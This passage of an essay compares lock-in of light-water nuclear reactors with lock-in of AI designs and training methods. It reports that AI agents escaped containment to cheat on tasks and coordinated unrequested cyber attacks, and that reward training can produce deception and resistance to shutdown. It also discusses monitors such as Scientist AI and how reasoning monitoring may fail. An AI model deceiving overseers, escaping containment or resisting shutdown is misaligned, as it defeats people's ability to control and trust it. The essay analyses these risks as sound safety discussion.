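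Sodium also caused trouble elsewhere. The Japanese reactor Monju had a sodium fire in 1995, stayed shut for most of the next two decades and never became a working power station. The Soviet BN-600 had many sodium fires but kept running. France's Superphénix, the largest fast reactor ever built, was out of action for more than half of its 13 years. Lyman adds that a core melting and slumping together can cause a small nuclear explosion in a fast reactor, a danger that light-water reactors do not share. A light-water core that slumps squeezes out the water it needs for a chain reaction. A fast reactor needs no moderator, so compacting its fuel can speed up the reaction. Early estimates for reactors like EBR-II and Fermi 1 put the energy of such an explosion at that of several hundred pounds of high explosive, far less than a nuclear bomb but possibly enough to break the reactor open.

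EBR-II itself is the best evidence on the other side. It ran for 30 years, usually at more than 70% of capacity while also serving as a test facility. Its designers put the core and main pumps in one large tank of sodium, so that leaks from the pipes inside did not matter. They also gave the steam generators double-walled tubes. Sackett also reports that its staff received a total radiation dose of less than 0.1 man-sieverts a year, compared with 2 to 3 at a light-water plant. But EBR-II had only about a fiftieth of a large plant's output, so its dose per megawatt could have been as high or higher.

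Graphite reactors have also had accidents. In October 1957 a fire broke out in an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in northern England, which made plutonium for weapons. Its operators had been heating the graphite to release energy that neutrons had stored in its crystal structure. In October 1969 some of the fuel melted in a gas-graphite power reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in France, a month before the French government dropped the design. High-temperature reactors had less dramatic failures. Germany's THTR-300 ran for the equivalent of only 423 days at full power before it closed in 1989, and the American plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed the same year after persistent equipment trouble.

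Chernobyl was much worse than any of these, and people often cite it as evidence against graphite reactors in general. The explosion on 26 April 1986 and the fire that followed killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within months and contaminated a large part of Europe. But the power surge came from the positive void coefficient of the RBMK design, and a gas-graphite reactor has no water in its core to boil. Chernobyl is a fair warning about fires in any graphite core, but its power surge is more relevant to large sodium-cooled reactors than to the British, French or Chinese gas designs.

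Accidents at light-water reactors followed the pattern Weinberg feared. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material got out. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power, and three boiling-water reactors melted down. The zirconium in their fuel casings, a metal Rickover had rushed into production for submarines, reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded and wrecked reactor buildings. The containments leaked, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

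Four large light-water reactors have melted down, compared with a handful of accidents in other types, but these totals reflect how many reactors of each type were built. Most reactors in operation use light water, and utilities never built more than a few large sodium-cooled ones. At three of the best-known sodium-cooled plants, some of the fuel melted or some of the sodium burned. There were too few of these plants to calculate a meaningful accident rate.

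Lyman concludes that nearly all the alternatives now under development offer too little improvement over light-water reactors to justify their risks. He rates the sodium-cooled and molten-salt designs as less safe, and finds too little information to judge the high-temperature gas reactors. He relied mostly on qualitative judgement, because the other designs have not been studied as rigorously as light-water reactors. This caution is sensible for a regulator, but it favors whichever reactor has the longest record. An abandoned design will always be more uncertain, partly because people stopped studying and operating it.

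### Which degree of path dependence?

On cost, the evidence supports first-degree path dependence, in which early events decide the outcome but nobody can show that it left people worse off. Heavy water is the strongest candidate for a cheaper reactor, but light water has since passed the load factors that made heavy water look superior. Sodium costs more for reasons that experience would not fully remove, and the uranium shortage that was supposed to justify it never came. The Commission's low ranking of pressurized water in 1954 is not good evidence of an avoidable mistake, because three of the four designs it ranked higher, the homogeneous, fast breeder and sodium-graphite reactors, did no better in practice, and the fourth, the boiling-water reactor, also uses light water. Cowan's theory implies that heavy water might have become cheaper still with as many orders as light water, but nobody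 can check.

There is a reasonable case that the safety loss was of the second degree, meaning that it became visible only in hindsight. The case applies to one family, the small helium-cooled reactors with graphite cores. In 2023, reactors of this type survived, at commercial scale, the kind of power failure that destroyed three reactors at Fukushima. Utilities had placed most of their light-water orders about half a century earlier. The size of the loss depends on how much extra people would have paid for that safety. Utilities had little reason to pay anything because the law capped their liability for an accident, and people living near the plants had no say in the choice.

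Third-degree path dependence requires a better course that someone knew about and could have taken. Nobody in the 1960s could have ordered a helium-cooled or molten-salt reactor of proven safety, so the choice of light water does not meet that test. The rush to large plants comes much closer. The Commission's own task force had described the danger by 1967, and utilities could have kept ordering smaller light-water reactors until someone tested emergency cooling at full scale. They would have paid more per kilowatt by the estimates of the day, though later cost records suggest that the large plants saved them nothing.

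## How hard has it been to build other reactors since?

Light water is still the usual choice half a century after American utilities stopped ordering reactors that they would finish. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists 417 operating units worldwide, of which 353, or about 85%, use light water. The share is higher among new plants, with light-water reactors making up 57 of the 62 units under construction on 9 December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025).

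| Type | Operating | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water | 308 | 55 |
| Boiling-water | 45 | 2 |
| Heavy-water | 46 | 1 |
| Gas-graphite | 8 | 0 |
| Water-cooled, graphite-moderated (the Chernobyl type) | 7 | 0 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 |
| High-temperature gas | 1 | 0 |

The number of pressurized-water reactors has kept growing since the 1970s, while the fleets of heavy-water reactors and even boiling-water reactors, their closest relative, have shrunk in recent years, according to the World Nuclear Association. All nine reactors that began construction in 2024 were pressurized-water units (IAEA, 2025).

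American companies no longer lead this market. The International Energy Agency finds that 94% of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. The IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) shows 77 units in progress on 17 July 2026, with 37 of them in China and none in the United States. China's main export model, the Hualong One, descends from reactors that France first built under a Westinghouse licence. Russia's models come from a separate Soviet line, but the Soviet navy also used pressurized water in its submarines, so the Soviet case doesn't show whether water would have prevailed without naval backing.

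### General Atomic's seven orders

General Atomic of San Diego sold a helium-cooled high-temperature reactor after light water had taken over. By 1975 it had received seven orders, but only one of those plants, Fort St. Vrain, ever ran.

The orders fit poorly with a strict reading of Arthur's model, in which no buyer chooses the trailing design once the leader is far enough ahead. Utilities had bought well over a hundred light-water reactors by then, yet some still chose helium-cooled ones. They had sensible reasons, including efficiency. The 330-megawatt Fort St. Vrain plant turned about 39% of its heat into electricity, compared with about a third in a light-water plant.

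Fort St. Vrain's troubles came mostly from its machinery. The blowers that circulated the helium ran on water-lubricated bearings, and the water leaked into the reactor, which had to stay shut while operators dried it out. General Atomic's other orders had collapsed before the plant entered commercial service in 1979, so its poor record can't have caused the collapse. Demand for electricity had slowed, and utilities were dropping light-water orders as well. Light water could survive the cancellations because dozens of its plants were already running, whereas General Atomic had one unfinished plant and, without the other orders, almost nothing to learn from.

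### What a new design has to overcome

American reactor safety rules developed alongside light-water reactors. One of the best known, which dates from the dispute over emergency cooling in the early 1970s, requires the fuel's metal casing to stay below about 1,200°C if the reactor loses its coolant. The rule explicitly covers only light-water reactors with uranium oxide fuel in zirconium-alloy casings. A molten-salt reactor with its fuel dissolved in the salt has no casing, so its developer has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept a different standard, usually without a precedent. Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, expects the same difficulty in countries that copied the American approach, which he calls highly prescriptive and legalistic.

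In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for any type of reactor. The resulting rules, called Part 53, concentrate on limiting the radiation that people could receive and the risk of accidents, and give designers more freedom in how they meet those limits. The NRC took more than five years to finish them, according to the Breakthrough Journal, which campaigns for new reactor types. The old rules made approval harder but not impossible, since TerraPower and Kairos Power, whose designs don't use water as coolant, both applied before Part 53 was ready and obtained construction permits.

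Fuel may be the harder problem. Most of the new designs need uranium enriched to just under 20%, about four times the level in light-water fuel. This is known as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Small cores lose more neutrons through their surface, and fast neutrons seldom split uranium-235, so small reactors and fast reactors both need more uranium-235 in their fuel. Enrichment companies have little reason to build HALEU plants before there are reactors to buy the fuel, and utilities have little reason to order reactors without a fuel supplier. TerraPower had expected to buy its first load from Russia, but it gave up that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and delayed its plant by at least two years.

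HALEU also worries people who work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium from 20% to weapons grade takes much less work than starting from 5%. The Breakthrough Journal replies that a country able to make ordinary reactor fuel already has the machines it needs for a bomb. That is true of a country with a large enrichment industry, but a small hidden plant would get much further with stolen HALEU than with ordinary fuel.

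Trained people are scarce because the United States has had no fast reactor in operation since EBR-II closed in 1994. An engineer who had run one at thirty would now be past sixty. Light-water operators can move between plants of similar design, and their companies exchange reports on faults. An opinion article in Nuclear Engineering International lists skilled workers, shared safety information, parts, fuel and regulation among the advantages that new vendors may not match for decades.

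A new reactor type then needs a first buyer. Suppose a light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a new type costs 150, and the new type gets 10% cheaper each time the number built doubles. The second plant costs 135 and the fourth 121.5. The fifteenth is the first to cost less than 100, and by then the first fourteen buyers have together paid about 208 more than they would have paid for light water, roughly the price of two light-water plants. Even if the new type is cheaper in the long run, no single utility gains by buying early.

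The starting figure of 150 is the middle of the range that Lyman cites for sodium-cooled reactors. If the first plant costs 125, the fifth is cheaper than light water, and the first four together cost only about 45 more than light-water plants would. But a steady 10% learning rate is generous, because American builders of light-water plants showed little sign of learning. A developer can also run out of money long before the fifth plant. Ultra Safe Nuclear, an American company that wanted to build a 15-megawatt gas reactor at a Canadian laboratory, filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, according to the Japanese industry association JAIF (2026). The application for a site licence there dates from March 2019 and is on hold.

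### Reactors under way in late 2026

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building the most advanced American project, a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming called Natrium. It should produce 345 megawatts and store some of its heat in tanks of molten salt to sell more electricity when demand is high. The NRC granted its construction permit, reportedly in March 2026. In Tennessee, Kairos is building two small reactors called Hermes, which are cooled by molten fluoride salt but keep their fuel in solid, coated particles. The first Hermes won't make electricity. The IAEA's July table lists no American reactors because the agency normally adds a power reactor only when builders pour the main concrete beneath it.

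The Department of Energy offers a quicker route. In May 2025 the president asked the department, by executive order, to have at least three advanced reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects for a Reactor Pilot Program. At least two of them, from Last Energy and Deep Fission, are small pressurized-water reactors.

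Four test reactors met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity reached criticality in June, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X did so on the day of the deadline. A fifth, Oklo's Groves, reached criticality in August on private land in Texas (Patel, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). In November Oklo announced that the department had cleared the reactor for testing and training (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*, 2026).

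The work has been fast, with Aalo saying it took less than eight months to go from breaking ground to a chain reaction. But all four reactors that met the deadline did so at zero power, meaning they produced almost no heat. In POWER's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026), John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, said the Antares test was neither electricity generation nor full-power operation. Physicists have known how to start a chain reaction in graphite since 1942. The problems at Hallam, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain came after startup, from pumps, plates and bearings, which a zero-power test hardly checks.

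On 1 July, Valar used its Ward 250 test reactor to run one Nvidia chip. The reactor is initially rated at 100 kilowatts of heat, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). The company has applied to build about 456 reactors on federal land in Utah, along with fuel and waste facilities and data centres, according to NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026). Together the reactors would produce about 9.6 gigawatts, with the first running in 2028 and the whole site possibly finished by 2032. Each would generate 25 megawatts of electricity, so it would have to produce several hundred times as much heat as the test reactor. Britain scaled up its advanced gas-cooled reactor almost 19 times, and that went badly even though it started from a plant that already generated useful amounts of power.

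The pilot reactors also avoid the licensing barrier because the Department of Energy can authorize reactors for research and demonstration. A commercial design still has to go to the NRC. NPR reports that the department quietly rewrote its internal safety and security rules before it approved Ward 250. A fast approval under those rules is weak evidence that the same design would pass an NRC review.

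China has gone further with one alternative than anyone else. Its HTR-PM, which passed the cooling tests of 2023, already supplies electricity commercially. A larger version at Xuwei will have six reactors driving one turbine and produce about 660 megawatts. The World Nuclear Association lists its construction start as 6 November 2026. China also runs an experimental thorium molten-salt reactor in the Gansu desert. It first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, and in 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that the reactor had turned some of its thorium into uranium fuel. Its thermal capacity is 2 megawatts, a quarter that of the molten-salt reactor Oak Ridge ran in the 1960s, so China has so far repeated an old experiment at a smaller scale, with thorium added.

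India's 500-megawatt sodium-cooled breeder at Kalpakkam reached criticality on 6 April 2026, according to JAIF. Construction began in 2004, so this took about 22 years, even though the government wanted the plant throughout. The World Nuclear Association notes that, of all the reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years, it is the only one whose builders never paused work.

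### Who is paying

The Navy paid for the first light-water reactors, and governments still pay much of the cost of the alternatives. China and India are building theirs through state bodies. The US government agreed to pay up to half the cost of Natrium, up to a cap. Antares, whose reactor isn't cooled by water, has raised more than $140 million from private investors, but its uranium came from a Department of Energy allocation. Its fuel is the same kind that Project Pele, the Army's transportable reactor, will use, and it has agreements with the Air Force, the Space Force and NASA. The armed forces are again an early customer for a reactor that ordinary utilities wouldn't buy.

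Technology companies are the new source of money for new reactors. In 2024, Google agreed to buy electricity from a series of Kairos reactors. Aalo and Crusoe, which builds computing sites for AI, plan a demonstration in Idaho in 2027 (Patel 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). A 10-megawatt reactor would run a data centre on the same site (Rigzone 2026, *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*). Such customers need a lot of steady power and, unlike regulated utilities, can decide for themselves to pay extra for it.

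But the same demand also helps light-water reactors. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner can restart it. A company that wants power by 2028 has a strong reason to keep an old plant running, since it already has its licence and most of its equipment.

### Is the lock loosening?

Lindberg draws on a 1996 paper by Cowan and Staffan Hultén for three things that can free a market from lock-in: a crisis in the established technology, a change in regulation, and a niche where a rival can grow. He thinks a crisis in light water would more likely end nuclear power altogether than send buyers to another design. The collapse of the American reactor market after 1975 supports his view. Since he wrote, Part 53 has changed the regulation, and data centres and military bases have emerged as potential niches.

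The Breakthrough Journal uses Rickover's memorandum to argue against light water. It argues that the practical reactor, in Rickover's sense, is the one under construction, which in the United States now means Natrium, Hermes and the pilot reactors. Nobody has started another AP1000, the large Westinghouse design that a Georgia utility finished building in 2024. The journal also cites a projection by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, that Natrium would cost about two-thirds as much as an AP1000.

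I would not put much weight on that projection, and the journal acknowledges that nobody will know what these designs cost until some exist. Utilities know from experience what the AP1000 costs, since two of them ran badly over budget. No Natrium plant has been completed, so its cost is still an estimate. Light-water reactors also looked cheap in 1965, before their actual costs were known.

The case for water-cooled reactors rests on what customers have bought. According to the article in Nuclear Engineering International, most small reactors on offer are also water-cooled, and the French developers of one, Nuward, redesigned it around proven components after talking to utilities. Canada's first small power reactor of this generation, at Darlington, is a boiling-water design. The article's assumption that data-centre owners would follow the utilities looks too confident, given Google's choice,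 and its suggestion that China had moved on from gas reactors was wrong.

Still, a dozen or so demonstrations and agreements are few compared with the 57 light-water reactors under construction, and most of the American ones have not yet had to sell any electricity. The better test will be whether anyone orders a second and third plant of the same new type after seeing what the first one cost. China is the only country close to doing this, and even at Xuwei the gas reactors will share the site with two Hualong One light-water reactors.

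## What in AI would correspond to the reactor design?

Cowan could compare light water with heavy water and gas-graphite because power stations of all three kinds were running. Anyone who claims that AI has settled on the wrong design has to name that design and a rival. Few people have compared AI with reactors, and writers on AI lock-in have compared different things.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, cite Cowan and describe light water as a design that early military demand locked in although it suited civilian use less well. They worry that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could follow the same path. A powerful but flawed design would gather momentum, researchers would explore fewer alternatives, and people would regret it once its full drawbacks appeared. They studied the momentum and the loss of variety,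 and found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated. They did not study the regret, which would require a rival that could have done better. Their summary of the reactor case also goes further than Cowan, who wrote that nobody could prove light water inferior.

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about the same study, uses cars instead of reactors as its example. It concedes that concentrating on one design might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends.

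Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about architecture, data and training will leave "foundational imprints" on later AI systems, and uses railway gauges as his example. The most important thing about a gauge is that connecting lines share it, so railways are a poor guide to whether the winning design was worse. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* is about why dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and possibly AI, get adopted at all, and it does not compare designs.

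### Four candidates

**The transformer** was a newcomer in 2017. Recurrent and convolutional networks had more years of work behind them, but it displaced them by scoring higher on translation and training faster. Light water, by contrast, started ahead of its rivals in the United States. The transformer's inventors, most of them at Google, wanted better machine translation, which is now a small part of its use. But nobody had to adopt it for other tasks on the strength of its translation scores, because researchers could test it on each new task cheaply.

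The transformer's main weakness is the amount of computation needed to compare every pair of words in a long passage. Newer rivals, such as state-space models, instead carry a running summary forward, as recurrent networks do. But some tasks depend on comparing pairs, such as finding the two most similar entries in a long list. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a proof by Alman and Yu that some tasks can't be solved by any method whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the input length. Dubach therefore expects hybrids that keep some attention rather than a full replacement. Moving to a hybrid would be like moving from pressurized-water to boiling-water reactors, a change within one family that leaves most of the suppliers in place. A hybrid would do little to make AI safer, since the usual safety worries do not come from attention.

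**Neural networks trained by gradient descent**, the usual method of adjusting parameters in many small steps, are a broader choice, and the one Klinger and colleagues have in mind. Rival approaches were older and, for a long time, more successful. In the 1950s researchers wrote programs that followed explicit logical rules, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which stored the knowledge of human specialists. An expert system for a power station might contain the rule that falling pressure and rising radiation in a room mean a leak. A person can read such a rule and correct it, which nobody can do with a single parameter in a neural network.

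Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and suitable chips. The OECD suggests that other techniques might have prevailed without those chips. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the dominance of deep learning to benchmarking, the practice of scoring systems on shared tests. Benchmarks favour methods that already perform well, much as the Commission's 1962 offer of money for "proven technologies" did. However, anyone can enter a benchmark, whereas civilian reactor designs never competed in an open contest of this kind.

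Deep learning then outperformed other methods at recognizing images, transcribing speech, translating and playing games. Rule-based systems are easier to inspect, but nobody has built one that can hold a general conversation or write software nearly as well. The case that deep learning is the inferior design therefore rests on what symbolic methods might have become with the same money, which Liebowitz and Margolis would call hypothetical path dependence.

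**Scaling** is a strategy, and its closest counterpart in nuclear power is the race to build bigger power stations. Its rivals are smaller, more specialized or more efficient models, which exist and work. Companies that run cloud computing businesses are a plausible sponsor. In the AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don’t really need all these data centers*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, says it is no accident that the industry locked into large-scale AI while these companies dominated the labs. They can bear the cost better than smaller competitors. But the cause could also run the other way, because if larger models worked better, labs would have needed the owners of large data centres whatever those owners wanted.

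Scaling matters most for safety because the reactor decision that came closest to being an avoidable mistake was also about size. Weinberg would have worried much less about small light-water plants. Smaller AI models are likewise less dangerous, mainly because they can do less.

**Accelerators** meet the sponsor condition best. Companies developed GPUs for video games, and the players who paid for them had no interest in neural networks, just as the Navy had no interest in cheap electricity. But chips correspond better to the enrichment plants the United States built for weapons than to the reactor. Those plants made light-water fuel cheap, and GPUs lowered the price of one kind of calculation, which gave an advantage to methods that rely on it. A different chip would not by itself make an AI system safer.

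### The training method as the design

Much of the current worry about AI safety concerns how developers train their models, which is not part of architecture in the strict sense. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce whatever earned a reward, such as approval from people who rate its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the first stage can teach a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that the second rewards answers for their effect on whoever judges them. They call the result implicit agency, meaning that a system pursues goals its designers never specified.

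Commercial needs helped to select this method, because companies wanted assistants whose answers customers would like. That demand influenced the choice roughly as the need for a compact submarine reactor influenced the choice of reactor design. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, says the pressure to win approval can produce flattery that seems harmless or, at worst, deception and resistance to being shut down.

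Recent incidents are evidence that the problem is real. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents do not establish that the training method is the only cause, or that another method would avoid them while producing equally capable systems. Bengio, like Weinberg, also has a rival design to promote.

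Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the steps to today's language models as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022. Expert systems are outside this tree. A rival training method would branch off late and could keep the neural networks, the chips and perhaps the transformer. It would be much easier to adopt than a sodium-cooled reactor was for a utility that had only run light-water plants.

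The most useful comparison is therefore between neural networks trained on imitation and reward and a network trained on neither. Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025, is the best-developed design for such a network.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI would start by separating claims from facts. Suppose a seller claims on a web page that a pill cures colds. A language model trained in the usual way learns to produce similar claims. Scientist AI would record that the seller made the claim on a certain date, and separately estimate the probability that the pill cures colds.

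If one such pill in ten works, and sellers make the claim for 95% of the pills that work and 90% of those that don't, the claim raises the probability that a pill works only from 10% to 10.5%. A positive trial result would raise it to 64% if such trials come out positive for 80% of the pills that work and 5% of those that don't. Scientist AI is supposed to do this kind of reasoning, known as Bayesian updating, over a very large collection of statements. A neural network called the Predictor approximates the answer, either directly or with the help of another network, the Explainer, which generates intermediate statements such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor then estimates the answer in light of each of these and averages the results.

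Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. If developers rewarded forecasts of bank runs for coming true, a system could score well by announcing runs, because frightened customers would withdraw their money. A system trained on a fixed set of past records cannot raise its score this way.

LawZero lists three pillars of agency, including goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to leave the Predictor without goals and put any ability to act in separate code that people can audit. Before this code releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the harm is 1% likely without the answer and 5% likely with it, the odds rise by a factor of 5.2, whose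 natural logarithm is 1.65. If the limit on that logarithm were 1, the system would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among the networks that training could start from, and that nothing in training favours them.

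The argument depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If a disaster needs ten underestimates, each with an independent chance of one in ten, its probability is one in ten billion. If a single flaw could cause all ten, the probability could be as high as one in ten. Reactor engineers saw this kind of shared failure at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the backup power. Bengio and colleagues exclude some shared flaws from their claim. Their guarantee is relative to what the training data imply, so the safety check can miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. They also exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and LawZero says that the argument does not by itself cover agents built on top of the Predictor.

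Nobody has yet built the whole system. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but don't give a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would first monitor agents built by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. In that role, Scientist AI would be more like an emergency cooling system added to a light-water plant than a different kind of reactor.

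### Proofs, readable networks and readable reasoning

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed another approach, called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within them. For software that controls a reactor's pumps, the world model would be the equations for heat and flow, and the specification might be that the fuel casing stays below 1,200°C. The verifier would have to prove that the software keeps the casing below that limit from every starting condition in the model.

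Engineers already prove properties of small programs and circuits in a similar way. The world model is the difficult part, because a proof covers only what the model includes. At Fermi 1, a model of the coolant flow would probably have left out the loose zirconium plate that blocked it. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to model, since its effects depend on what people do after reading its answers. No such assistant has a proof of this kind.

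Other researchers try to make the network itself readable. In an ordinary network, most numbers in one layer affect most numbers in the next, so it is hard to trace why the network produced a given answer. Researchers can force most of the parameters to zero during training, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others and a person can trace which parts produce a simple behaviour. A group at OpenAI did this with small models in 2025, but they needed far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability.

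Reading a model's reasoning is the only one of these approaches that developers can already apply to their most capable models. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each word it produces, so for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, and then add them. A person or another AI system can read this text and look for signs of deception. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this opportunity is valuable but fragile. Further training could make the text an unreliable record of what the model is doing, and developers could move to models that reason in hidden lists of numbers that nobody can read.

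OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, a finding it had little reason to invent. This happened without a switch to a rival architecture, which fits the view that training matters more than the transformer does.

Readable reasoning came with the transformer without anyone planning it as a safety measure, much as a light-water reactor's chain reaction slows when its water boils away because the water is also the moderator. Some rival architectures could be less safe because they do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. Someone who wants safer AI might therefore reasonably want to keep the transformer and change how developers train it.

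### Paper designs

A sceptic can fairly say that Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI are what Rickover would have called academic reactors, since nobody has had to make one work. The version of his list in Crooked Timber's *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025) also describes such a reactor as "very flexible in purpose". LawZero likewise expects Scientist AI to serve several purposes, including monitoring other systems and speeding up research in medicine, climate change and cybersecurity.

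Gas-cooled reactors, a rival to light water, were further along than Scientist AI is now. Britain had gas-graphite reactors supplying its grid in 1956, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Scientist AI is closer to the homogeneous reactor, the Atomic Energy Commission's favourite in 1954, since the case for Scientist AI also rests on calculations.

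Supporters reply that a design doesn't get built until someone pays for it. Bengio makes a version of this argument in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The plan is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to train it at the scale of the leading models. Bengio says it needs that scale because it must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors. Scientist AI is therefore compatible with scaling and accelerators. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

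LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). Canada and Germany have since agreed to provide C$300 million (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*), which LawZero announced at a conference in September 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). Allowing for inflation, the C$300 million is roughly a tenth of what the United States spent on getting *Nautilus* to sea.

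The history of reactors partly supports each side. Patient funding made Canada's heavy-water reactors reliable, but Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors went badly even with government backing. Funding would give Scientist AI a fair trial, which the homogeneous reactor never had at full scale. The trial will need to compare how well the Predictor and an ordinary model trained at the same cost answer questions. If the Predictor needs several times as much computation to do as well, it will be in the same position as the sodium-cooled reactor, with an extra cost that further experience may not remove.

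## Are the forces that favoured light water at work in AI?

Any rival to the current way of building AI would have to compete with a design that already has customers, tools and trained staff. Helium-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors had the same problem with light water. The Navy's needs had put light water ahead, and it stayed ahead because of accumulated experience, the neglect of other designs, large orders at artificially low prices, and governments in a hurry. All of these have counterparts in AI, but some are much weaker than others.

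### Chips that came from video games

The Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, and utilities later adopted them. Similarly, neural networks run on GPUs, which were first developed for video games. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

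Neural networks themselves lost out at first. Researchers had worked out most of the method by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how much to adjust each parameter. But they had to train on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which fetch numbers from memory through a single channel. This made multiplying large grids of numbers too slow for networks with many layers to be practical until researchers began using GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could pick out cats in images. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

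The same hardware is inefficient for methods that do not consist of large matrix multiplications. Suppose a layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of one million parameters, and researchers find that they can set 90% of them to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. The layer now needs only 100,000 multiplications, but a chip designed for full grids multiplies the zeros too, so it still does a million. Software can skip the zeros, but then it has to look up where each remaining parameter belongs, and most of the chip's multipliers sit idle during the lookups. If only 5% of them are busy, the smaller layer takes twice as long as the full one.

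Deleting scattered parameters in this way, called unstructured pruning, was one of Hooker's examples of a successful technique that the chips of 2020 did not support. Hooker expected chip makers to add support, as a few already had, because pruning makes existing commercial models cheaper. They have less reason to adapt their chips to a new design that has no customers.

Hooker's main example of such a design is the capsule network, a type of image-recognition system. Its inventors wanted to improve on convolutional networks, which cope badly with rotated objects and with how the parts of an object fit together. In a capsule network, small groups of neurons that detect parts pass their results to whichever larger group best agrees with them. This runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Testing capsule networks at a large scale therefore costs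 far more than testing designs that use the usual operations. Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, a difficulty Cowan also had with reactors that nobody ordered.

Some neglected ideas would have run well on a GPU. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe two features of biological neurons that artificial ones lack. Real neurons send brief spikes and respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy. Researchers have proposed spiking networks since the 1990s, but standard hardware suits them badly. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial ones add first and transform the sum. Copying this second feature would often mean changing one line of code, yet few researchers have adopted it. Fishman and Hancox-Li explain that researchers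 care about results and have little interest in making networks resemble the brain. Hardware can't explain the neglect of this second feature, and it may not fully explain the neglect of other ideas.

GPUs strongly influenced AI, but they favoured a broad class of designs. Convolutional networks also ran on them, and were the leading image-recognition systems for years before the transformer existed. By buying GPUs, game players helped designs based on matrix multiplication succeed, and the transformer then beat other designs of that kind. The Navy's influence was narrower because it favoured one type of reactor.

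### Tools, skills and chips that suit the winner

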